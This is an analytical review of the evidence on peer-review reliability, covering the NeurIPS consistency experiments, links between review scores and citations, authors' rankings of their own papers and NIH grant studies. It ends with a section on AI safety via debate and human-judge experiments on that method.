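Seven years later the conference had grown to 9,122 submissions, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale as programme chairs in 2021, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They copied 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who didn't know about the experiment. The table covers the 882 papers still under review when authors received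 their first reviews. The rows for random decisions show the results expected if two committees with the same acceptance rates chose papers at random.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreements, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, with random decisions | 39% | 35% |
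| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same, with random decisions | 74% | 77% |

The 23% disagreement rate and the turnover of half the accepted papers come from the same 203 disagreements, divided by different totals. Dividing by all 882 papers gives 23.0%. Dividing by the 401 acceptances the two committees made between them (99 papers twice and 203 once) gives 50.6%. The first figure is lower because it counts the papers both committees rejected, which were most of the submissions, as agreement, while the second leaves them out. In general, if each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*, the share of accepted papers that would change is *d* / (2*a*). The first figure is more useful to an author who wants to know how likely a second committee is to reverse a decision, and the second to a reader who wants to know how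 much of the programme depends on luck.

In both experiments, agreement between the committees was about a third of the way from random to complete. There is no sign that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew fivefold, but the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a moderate change. From that sample, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were rerun. The 2021 disagreement rate is calculated as if the committees agreed on the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the rate would be 203 of 764, or 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 rate.

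### Selectivity and the best papers

In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for oral presentations or "spotlights", the honours for the best work, and agreed on only three. Random selection would have produced about one match. When one committee chose a paper for an oral, which happened six times, the other always accepted it as an ordinary poster. When one committee chose a paper for a spotlight, the other accepted it in 22 of 48 cases (46%). That is about twice the acceptance rate for all the duplicated papers, but no higher than the rate for papers that one committee chose as ordinary posters (49%).

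Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This is because a stricter cut-off leaves the committees choosing among papers that differ less. When they counted only the committees' firmer acceptances, which lowered the acceptance rate to 16%, one committee rejected 63% of the papers the other accepted. Raising the rate to 34% reduced the figure to 43%, but relative to chance this was no better than the actual decisions.

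They also asked area chairs and their supervisors about the 203 disputed papers and received answers about 99. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the respondent think the other committee was right. Some committees had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed, but the conference eventually rejected only four of the disputed papers for a fatal flaw. Most disagreements were therefore probably about how much a paper's strengths and weaknesses mattered. On 24 papers, however, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

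The organisers of the 2021 experiment could not stop some authors from putting more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. This weakness may have added to the disagreement between the committees. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

### What a review score contains

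Cortes and Lawrence explained the disagreement with a model that splits each score into three parts:

score = paper quality + reviewer leniency + individual opinion

Suppose reviewers in general would give a paper 6 out of 10. A lenient reviewer who adds half a point to everything, but likes this paper one point less than others do, gives it 5.5. The model can separate paper quality, leniency and individual opinion because each paper has several reviewers and most reviewers score several papers. Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores to estimate the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of each part. It was 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion.

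Organisers can remove the leniency part by adjusting the scores of harsh and generous reviewers. The remainder is split almost evenly between paper quality and individual opinion (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50), which is the source of the claim that reviewing at NeurIPS was "50% subjective". "Paper quality" here means whatever reviewers have in common, including any prejudice they share, and "individual opinion" includes careless reading as well as taste.

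The 50% is also probably too low. Cortes and Lawrence check it against the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.55 with a standard error of 0.065, and find the two figures consistent. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. By the averaging formula used earlier for grant reviewers, averages of three should correlate at

3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

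which is about three standard errors above what the committees achieved. The same discrepancy appears in their simulation, where committees of three agreed on about 63% of accepted papers, not the 50% in the experiment. They attribute this gap to the small sample and to simplifications in the simulation. A simpler explanation is that the committees' scores really did correlate at only about 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation and a 25% acceptance rate imply that the committees would share 51% of accepted papers and disagree on about 25% of all papers, almost exactly what happened.

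A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviewers implies about 0.29 for single reviewers, so individual opinion would account for about 70% of an adjusted score. The 0.55 is close to the 0.61 found for NIH applications and journal manuscripts. The model may have overestimated agreement because reviewers on one committee influence each other. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) makes this point about a similar model of ICLR, another conference. If reviewers move closer together during discussion, the model counts their convergence as paper quality. This would apply to NeurIPS only if the model used scores from after the discussion.

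### Seven years of citations

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 submissions. They compared the logarithm of one plus each paper's citation count with its average review score, adjusted for reviewer leniency.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so Cortes and Lawrence found no relation. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by title and author and found 680. Of these, 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals, and the rest were only online. For the 680 papers, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

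Part of this contrast comes from range restriction. Accepted papers all have high scores, while rejected papers' scores range from very low to just below the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, the scores of accepted papers vary about two-thirds as much as those of rejected papers. If citations rose equally steeply with scores in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower still, but the remaining difference of 0.10 is only about 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

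The correlation among accepted papers is also probably above zero. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores with the logarithm of citations per month for thousands of accepted papers. The correlation was 0.09 at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and 0.10 in 2023, with more than 2,200 papers each year, and between 0.12 and 0.19 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023. A sample of 414 would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.09 more than half the time, so the 2014 result doesn't contradict the later ones. Part of the correlation could come from attention, because papers with high scores are more likely to get an oral or spotlight presentation, which brings readers. The correlations also exclude papers with no citations.

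The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers has the same problems as the journal studies. Papers with good scores may have been cited more because other leading conferences accepted them, which would inflate the correlation. But Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the rejected papers, and if these were mostly weak, leaving them out understates the reviewers' accuracy. Even if 0.22 is correct, scores account for about 5% of the variation in citations, which is modest evidence that reviewers are good at spotting poor papers.

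The experiment's committees repeated each other's rejections 82% of the time and their acceptances only about half the time, but this difference reflects only the low acceptance rate. They rejected about 74% of papers, so random decisions would have repeated 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. For both rejections and acceptances, the committees' agreement was a third of the way from the random rate to full agreement.

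The 0.05 and 0.22 suggest that reviewers may do slightly better at the bottom of the scale than at the top, but the evidence is weaker than Cortes and Lawrence's summary of it. The 2021 experiment allows a better test. The conference accepted the 99 papers that both committees wanted and 199 that only one did, so both groups had the same venue. If committees can recognise influential work, the 99 should collect more citations on average. Beygelzimer and colleagues report only the decisions and don't make this comparison.

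### Asking reviewers about impact directly

The sociology reviewers in the previous section may have failed to predict citations because nobody had asked them to. In 2014, NeurIPS also asked each reviewer to score a paper's impact, independently of its quality. Reviewers could rate the work either as possibly having a major impact on part of the community or as incremental and unlikely to have much impact. A flawed paper that opened a new direction could therefore score well.

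Among accepted papers, the impact score correlated with citations at 0.16, against 0.05 for the quality score. This is some evidence that reviewers predict influence better when they consider it separately from quality, though still not well. The two committees' impact scores correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation between their quality scores. Impact was scored on a two-point scale, which loses information and could partly explain the low correlation.

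The best predictor was the reviewer's confidence in their review, which correlated with citations at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. Reviewers' confidence could instead reflect the popularity of the topic. The form asked reviewers to give the highest confidence only if they were "very familiar with the relevant literature", and many people write papers on subjects that many reviewers know well.

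Citations do depend heavily on subject. Hoepner and colleagues trained a model to predict citations from a paper's title and abstract alone, using a collection of computational linguistics papers. Given two papers, it picked the more cited one 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result isn't directly comparable with the reviewers' record at NeurIPS, because the collections differ. But the model couldn't judge whether a paper's experiments were sound, since it never saw them, so some of what makes papers highly cited has little to do with what reviewers are supposed to assess.

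### Authors who ranked their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, such as which result was hard to get and which idea might lead to further work, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey in which the median NeurIPS 2021 author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the conference accepted about a quarter of papers. Su and colleagues, whose ICML data on rebuttals appeared earlier, avoided this problem by asking authors only to rank their own submissions, so that no author could claim every paper was the best.

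The researchers emailed all 18,535 authors immediately after the ICML 2023 submission deadline, before any reviews existed. In response, 1,342 authors with more than one submission ranked their own papers, covering 2,592 of the conference's 6,538 submissions. The researchers then counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024 and compared each author's first-ranked paper with their last-ranked one.

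| | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, average citations | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, median | 8 | 6 |
| Rejected papers, average citations | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, median | 3 | 2 |

The averages differ by a factor of two, but the medians are much closer, so most of the gap comes from a few highly cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14, only three fewer, had the highest reviewer score among some author's submissions.

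Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own submissions predict citations better than review scores do. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked higher averaged 13.5 more citations than the others, while those that reviewers gave higher final scores averaged 7.9 more. This difference comes largely from one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first although reviewers scored it below their other submissions. Without that paper, the gap would be about 10 citations for authors' rankings and about 11 for reviewers' scores. Both methods gave the same upper quartiles (the citation count that a quarter of papers exceed), 21 for the favoured papers and 15 for the others.

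Finding a paper with 979 citations matters if the aim is to identify hits, but one such paper can't establish that authors find hits more reliably than reviewers do. The result for rejected papers is stronger. Their authors' rankings produced a gap of 6 citations, compared with 0.8 for the reviewers' final scores, and no single paper accounts for the difference.

### What the rankings can't show

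The design's strength is that it compares papers by the same author, which holds the author's fame and, largely, the field constant. But a conference has to choose between papers by different people, and an author's ranking of their own papers doesn't show how their best one compares with a stranger's. Co-authors in the NeurIPS 2021 survey also disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time.

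Sixteen months is also a short time to measure influence, and it favours papers that people can use at once. Many papers were missing too, because the researchers kept a submission only if they could find a paper with nearly the same title and authors. This reduced 2,592 submissions to 1,527 and would tend to exclude papers that their authors rewrote and renamed after rejection.

The authors may have helped their favourites to succeed. Su and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Excluding authors' citations of their own work didn't change the result, and favourites had gone online only four days earlier on average than the last-ranked papers. Favourites also had more than twice as many citations in the first two months after the conference opened, which Su and colleagues think is too early for publicity at the conference to have had an effect. This rules out only publicity at the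 conference. More than half of the submissions were online before the authors received reviews, so an author could have been promoting a favourite for months by the time the conference opened. The data also can't show whether favourites succeeded because they were promising or because their authors chose to build on them and tell others about them.

Authors may also have known how other people had responded to their papers. Over a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline, and another conference had already rejected some of them. Su and colleagues note that authors' last-ranked papers were more likely to have been rejected before. So part of what looks like authors' private insight may come from previous reviewers' decisions.

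### When the ranking affects the decision

Authors at ICML 2023 had nothing to gain from how they ranked their papers, which is the main reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a conference that uses the rankings. The proposed method for using them is the Isotonic Mechanism, devised by Weijie Su, one of the researchers. It changes the review scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's order. If reviewers give paper A a 5 and paper B a 6, and the author ranks A higher, both become 5.5. If the scores already agree with the author's order, they stay the same.

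Su has shown that ranking their own papers honestly is authors' best strategy under certain assumptions about what they want. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) responds to critics who doubt those assumptions. One problem arises if the conference accepts every paper above a fixed score. Suppose the cut-off is 6 and an author has a strong paper with an 8 and a weak one with a 5.5. An honest ranking leaves both scores unchanged, and the weak paper is rejected. If the author ranks the weak paper first, the mechanism averages the two scores to 6.75 and both are accepted. Authors might also favour a paper on which they are first author, or one by a student who needs a job. Because the main conferences are held every year, authors could learn which tactics work.

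The researchers accept these concerns. They propose using the adjusted scores mainly to point area chairs towards papers that need another look, since authors gain less from gaming a system that only draws attention to papers. Only 24.3% of ICML 2023 authors had two or more submissions, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author, so most papers could be included. The critics also worried that people with many submissions would benefit most. Dividing long rankings into blocks by topic spreads the benefit more evenly, and in the 2023 data it still reduced the average squared error in scores by about 21%. This error measures how well the adjusted scores estimate the score reviewers would give on average, so reducing it makes the scores more reliable but doesn't show that they predict impact any better.

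ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, is the first real test of adjusted scores. The organisers are using them in their decisions as part of a randomised experiment. The researchers expected to report results later in 2026. Two of them hold organising posts at the conference, so an independent analysis would be useful.

A limit on submissions is a simpler way to use authors' knowledge of their own papers, because they must choose which ones to send. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, limits each author to 20 submissions from October 2026. Authors have little reason to misjudge their own work when making this choice, but they may pick the papers most likely to please reviewers.

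### Conferences since 2021

No other conference appears to have repeated the NeurIPS experiments. In an October 2026 preprint, Huang describes them as the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would reverse a decision. They are hard to run because the organisers must recruit enough people to review hundreds of papers twice.

Huang instead estimated disagreement from public review scores for 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. The method separates variation between papers from variation between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. It gives a disagreement rate of 20 to 25%, with no reliable trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 result, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that reached a decision, but the actual rate was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably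 a little too low.

A second analysis of ICLR papers from the same period, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research (2026)*, used the citation network to measure how disruptive each paper was, meaning roughly how far it sent later research in a new direction. Review scores had essentially no correlation with this measure. The 8,586 accepted papers and 13,716 rejected ones had almost the same average disruptiveness, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, against 9.5% of the accepted ones. With so many papers, a lack of data can't explain the result. But recent papers have had little time to redirect a field, and if the measure is mostly noise, even excellent reviewers' scores would not correlate with it.

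*APRES* (2026) tests a system that revises papers using reviews by large language models, and also compares the consistency of AI and human reviewers. Greater consistency wouldn't show that AI reviewers judge better, because reviewers built from similar or identical models will tend to make the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference must make errors, inconsistent ones may do less harm, because a good but unfashionable paper then has a chance with the next committee. It would lose that chance if every conference used the same AI reviewer.

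The conferences now trying AI reviews may not provide evidence of how accurate those reviews are. AAAI, an artificial intelligence association, added reviews by a language model to the human ones at its 2026 conference. It did not let the model give numerical ratings or decide which papers to accept. This protects authors from being scored or rejected by an untested model, but it leaves researchers without AI scores to compare with later citations.

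## What the cases have in common and where they conflict

The table lists the main comparisons of experts' judgments with later impact, and gives a correlation (*r*) wherever the published figures allow one. It leaves out experiments that measured only agreement among reviewers, such as the one Beygelzimer and colleagues ran at NeurIPS in 2021.

| Judges | Stage | Works | Outcome | Strength of the relation | What the design can't show |
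|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH panels (Li and Agha) | Grant proposals | 137,215, all funded | Citations to the grant's papers | *r* ≈ 0.09; 15% fewer citations per standard deviation of score | How rejected proposals would have done |
| NIH panels (Fang and colleagues) | Grant proposals | 102,740, all funded, with scores of 20 or better | Citations to the grant's papers | *r* ≈ 0.09 | How rejected proposals would have done; the effect of the award year |
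| NIH panels (Park and colleagues) | Grant proposals | 12,656 funded, 2,790 of them with stimulus money | A paper in the top 5% for citations | 7% of regular grants that published anything, 4% of stimulus grants | How much of the gap comes from shorter projects |
| Novo Nordisk reviewers (Franzoni and colleagues) | Grant proposals | 5,769, with results for the funded ones | Citations (logarithm) | *r* ≈ 0.12 for specialists, 0 for others | Whether specialists received easier proposals |
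| Economics referees (Card and DellaVigna) | Journal submissions | About 30,000, accepted and rejected | Citations | Clear, even among rejected papers | Whether well-known authors' extra citations reflect quality or fame |
| Medical referees (Siler and colleagues) | Journal submissions | 89 rejected, 40 accepted | Citations | Weak among rejected papers, uncertain among accepted ones | Anything but a strong relation among accepted papers |
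| Sociology referees (Teplitskiy and Bakanic) | Journal submissions | 167, all published | Citations | Not distinguishable from zero | How rejected papers did |
| NeurIPS 2014 reviewers (Cortes and Lawrence) | Conference papers | 414 accepted, 680 rejected | Citations (logarithm) | *r* = 0.05 for accepted papers, 0.22 for rejected ones | What became of 584 other rejected papers |
| ICML 2023 reviewers (Su and colleagues) | Conference papers | 1,527, accepted and rejected | Citations after 16 months | Authors' highest- and lowest-scored papers: 25.6 against 17.6 if accepted, 10.0 against 9.2 if rejected | How papers by different authors compare |

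The four comparisons with more than 10,000 works all found that better-rated work received more citations. Most of the smaller ones found a relation too weak to distinguish from chance, as we'd expect if their reviewers predicted about as well as NIH panels. Reviewers therefore know something about future impact, but their knowledge shows clearly only across thousands of works and helps very little with any single decision.

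Noise in citation counts must weaken all these figures. But Clancy points out that other researchers have found much stronger predictors of citations despite the same noise, so some of the weakness must come from the reviewers.

The correlation for Franzoni and colleagues is uncertain for another reason. In a footnote, they report a rank correlation of 0.22 between scores and results without saying which result they used. That figure is hard to reconcile with their main finding that scores in general predicted little, so the table uses correlations calculated from their average citations.

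### What a weak correlation is worth

Suppose that scores and outcomes both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. If a funder compares two proposals, the gap between their scores and the gap between their outcomes also correlate at *r*. The funder picks the better proposal when the two gaps point the same way, and the chance of that is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.09, the arcsine is 0.090, and dividing by π gives 0.029, so the funder picks the better proposal 53% of the time.

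A funder who takes the top-scored of ten proposals does better than one who picks at random by an average of

*r* × 1.54 standard deviations

because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected outcome is only *r* times as far above its own mean as the score is.

The logarithms of citation counts roughly follow a bell curve. The grants Li and Agha studied had a median of 116 citations and a mean of 291, which would imply a standard deviation of about 1.36 in the natural logarithms. The last two columns of the next table use that figure to estimate the citations that the top-scored of ten proposals would bring.

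| Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two | Gain from the top-scored of ten | Extra citations, on average | Chance of a top-1% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 0.14 standard deviations | 20% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 standard deviations | 77% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 standard deviations | 145% | 4.5% |

The 0.09 row is a fair description of funded NIH grants. Fang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.54 for telling grants above the median from those below it, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 under the same assumptions. Skewed citations can't distort the AUC because it depends only on the order of the grants.

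Reviewers may predict citations better across all submissions than among accepted or rejected papers alone. If citations rise equally steeply with scores throughout the range, the correlation of 0.22 among rejected NeurIPS papers implies about 0.3 for all submissions, but the 0.05 among accepted papers implies only about 0.1. The earlier estimates for all NIH applications were 0.16 and 0.4. No group of reviewers in the first table reached 0.5.

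A small improvement in selection matters more when outcomes vary a lot. If every project's output were within about 10% of the average, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would add only 1.4% to a funder's results. For citations, the same gain adds 20%, because a few projects receive thousands of them and a slightly better chance of funding one raises the average. At *r* = 0.09, a funder who made 1,000 awards, each to the top-scored of ten proposals, would expect 14 top-1% results, compared with 10 from a lottery.

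But this funder would hardly notice the advantage. If another funder chose by lottery, each would need to make about 400 awards before the gap between their average results, even on a log scale, reached twice its standard error. At 20 awards a year, that would take 20 years.

### Whether reviewers spot the best or the worst

Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative among the best proposals and saw no sign that panels screened out work that would be little cited. Cortes and Lawrence found nearly the opposite at NeurIPS, where scores predicted citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Franzoni and colleagues found that specialists' poor scores were accurate but their good scores were too optimistic.

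Boudreau agrees with the second view. After collecting 52 published experiments on peer review, he concludes that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. He plausibly suggests that this is because reviewers have to judge new work by existing knowledge, which helps least at the edge of a field. But he notes that the experiments didn't measure how good the work was, so they are evidence about how reviewers behave, not about whether their forecasts are right.

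Benda and Engels cite a similar finding, that reviewers are twice as likely to agree on which work to reject as on which to accept. As with the NeurIPS committees, chance alone could produce this pattern. It would do so here if each referee rejected two-thirds of manuscripts at random.

The studies of later impact are better evidence, and several differences between them could explain the conflict.

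**Funded work or all submissions.** Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so the applications that panels most clearly disliked are missing. Most research on grants has the same gap. Franzoni and colleagues list five earlier comparisons of panel scores with results, and four of them covered only funded projects. These studies can't show whether panels screen out bad proposals. By contrast, Cortes and Lawrence's 680 rejected papers include some with very low scores.

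The two studies also conflict less about good work than their conclusions suggest, because 414 accepted papers are too few to rule out a relation as strong as the one found among NIH grants.

NeurIPS reviewers score individual papers, while NIH panels score grants, which led to an average of 7.4 papers each in Li and Agha's sample. A grant score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14.8% fewer citations and 7.3% fewer papers, or about 8% fewer citations per paper. So roughly half of the panels' apparent skill at predicting citations was skill at predicting how many papers a team would publish.

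This also weakens the evidence that panels can't screen out little-cited work. Suppose a panel scores one grant better than another. The better-scored grant leads to ten papers, four of them in the bottom half for citations, and the other leads to six, three of them in the bottom half. The better-scored grant produced more little-cited papers, but they make up a smaller share of its total, 40% against 50%. Li and Agha counted papers per grant, so by their measure this panel would seem to have failed at screening, even though it preferred the grant whose papers were less likely to be little-cited.

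Li and Agha drew their curves after controlling for the applicant's career record, and Cortes and Lawrence made no such adjustment. If a panel gives a poor score to someone who has published little, and the project then produces little, the panel has screened out weak work. Under Li and Agha's method, that success counts as an effect of the applicant's record. They didn't publish curves without these controls, so we can't tell how much of the panels' screening the record accounts for.

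Range restriction makes the NeurIPS reviewers look worse on accepted papers because a narrow range weakens a correlation. It doesn't make a slope steeper, so it can't explain why Li and Agha's curves are steepest at the top.

The percentile scale may explain part of that. Percentiles are ranks, so they understate differences in merit among applications at the extremes. If merit follows a bell curve, the gap in merit between the 5th and 10th percentiles is about twice the gap between the 20th and 25th. A panel that judged merit equally well throughout the range would therefore seem better at distinguishing among its best-scored applications. Li and Agha found that a one-point better score went with 2.9% more citations among grants with scores of 15 or better, compared with 1.6% in the whole sample. The percentile scale could account for most of that difference.

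But it can't explain their result on hit papers. The gap in top-0.1% papers between percentiles 0 and 10 was more than 100 times the gap between percentiles 20 and 30, but the difference in merit would be only three or four times as large. This is the best evidence that reviewers recognise some exceptional work.

The Novo Nordisk results fit Li and Agha's better than Franzoni and colleagues' summary suggests. Much of the optimism Franzoni and colleagues found comes from how they measured errors, and they have little evidence on poor scores. In the ranking itself, specialists could tell very good proposals from good ones.

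Li found in 2017 that panel members familiar with the work helped to identify strong proposals but not weak ones, which still favours the view that reviewers mainly spot the best. Her study included rejected applications, so missing data can't explain the result, although favouritism might.

Taken together, the studies are consistent with reviewers having modest skill across the whole scale, plus some extra ability at the NIH to recognise exceptional proposals. This explanation fits at least as well as one in which reviewers are better at one end of the scale than the other, so the studies don't show such a difference.

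### Reviewers and cheaper methods

A lottery is the cheapest alternative, and reviewers beat it by about 20% in average citations, on the figures above for funded NIH grants. Simple facts about an application also predict citations surprisingly well. In Li and Agha's regressions, grants that renewed an existing project received 63% more citations than new grants with the same score and applicant record. (They report 49% because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) A new grant would need a score about 31 percentile points better to match that. Applicants with a medical degree received 25% more citations than those without one, an advantage equal to that of a score about 14 percentile points better.

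A funder that used these facts to choose grants would get more citations but not necessarily better science. Renewals build on work that has already succeeded, so a funder that always preferred them would start nothing new. Li and Agha suggest that doctors may be cited more because of the journals they publish in and the citation habits of their fields.

Past publications are the most obvious alternative to reviewers for predicting impact, but no study in the table compares the two directly. Li and Agha show that reviewers' scores contain information that the publication record doesn't. Even when they controlled for applicants' publications in much finer detail, a score one point better was still associated with 1.3% more citations. They don't report how well the record alone predicts citations, so a funder can't tell how much it would lose by dropping reviewers.

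At ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did for rejected papers, and about as well for accepted papers once one very highly cited paper is excluded. These rankings take almost no effort to collect, but they can't help a funder choose between different people's work.

A model trained on titles and abstracts may be the strongest competitor to expert reviewers. Hoepner and colleagues' model picked the more cited of two computational linguistics papers 66.5% of the time. The formula for two proposals converts this to a correlation of about 0.5, well above the correlation for any group of reviewers in the first table. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers in some ways, because most of them judged work that had already passed a selection, and the grant reviewers had only a plan to read.

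Franzoni and colleagues note that experts in other fields, such as consumer behaviour and geopolitics, have rarely forecast better than basic algorithms. Results are more encouraging for social science. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that the average forecast predicted experimental results quite well, although forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than others.

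A model that predicts citations from an abstract has probably learned which topics are popular. A funder that relied on it would put more money into subjects that many people already work on, and the citations that followed would make the choice look right.

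## What the record implies for people who judge AI debates about research

A person judging an AI debate about research makes the same kind of forecast as a grant reviewer, and probably starts with about the same modest skill. Researchers have tested whether hearing two AI systems argue helps people judge questions of fact, but apparently not whether it helps them choose research.

### How a debate works

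Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer, or even check, without help. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
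5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side doesn't think another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't see every possible argument, but if Alice and Bob always make their strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

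The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, because a system defending a false answer will eventually have to say something its opponent can show to be false.

They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge can't count them. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the two disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

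Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates in place of people. After training, the debating system can answer questions without holding a debate.

### Tests with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online to judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, a setup researchers call *consultancy*.

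Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly after consultancy. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. Guessing would get 50%, so debate clearly corrected mistaken beliefs in this group but didn't clearly make people more accurate than chance. If we include the participants who read a debate and then discussed it, accuracy after reading but before discussion was about 61%, which is hard to explain by chance.

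Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

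Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

The table compares these results with an earlier experiment from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The starting figure in the table's last row comes from people who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

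| Study | Questions | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Khan and colleagues | Comprehension of a hidden story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |

Khan and colleagues' judges did best, probably because the debaters could read the story that contained the answer and a tool confirmed whether each quotation came from it. The judges couldn't read the story, so their task was to extract the answer from the debaters.

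Debate has done less well when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models in place of human judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. But where the debaters had no hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier experiments, in which people argued for only one or two turns, also found no significant gain.

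All of these questions had answers the researchers could check. No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge debates over which research to pursue and then compared their verdicts with what the research achieved. The closest work uses AI judges, easier outcomes or both.

Google's Co-Scientist generates scientific hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament where a language model simulates a scientific debate between two ideas and picks a winner. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that, for one of the two models tested, prompting for a debate produced better rankings than prompting for a simple comparison, especially among the best-rated ideas. The developers checked the ratings against the accuracy of answers, not against later impact. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a system that uses debates among AI agents to train a model to propose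 research ideas, but other language models then rated the ideas.

### Reasons for pessimism

The judge would have the same training and tastes as a reviewer, and would have read the same literature. The debaters would have learned from that literature too. If a whole field undervalues an idea, the debater arguing for it will probably lack the best reasons for it, and the judge will be slow to believe the reasons the debater does have.

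The options would also be closer in merit than in any of the experiments. Carro and colleagues' judges chose between a true statement and a false one. Two research plans that someone thinks are worth debating are usually both plausible, and reviewers agree least about such proposals. When the options barely differ, the verdict depends more on which side argued better.

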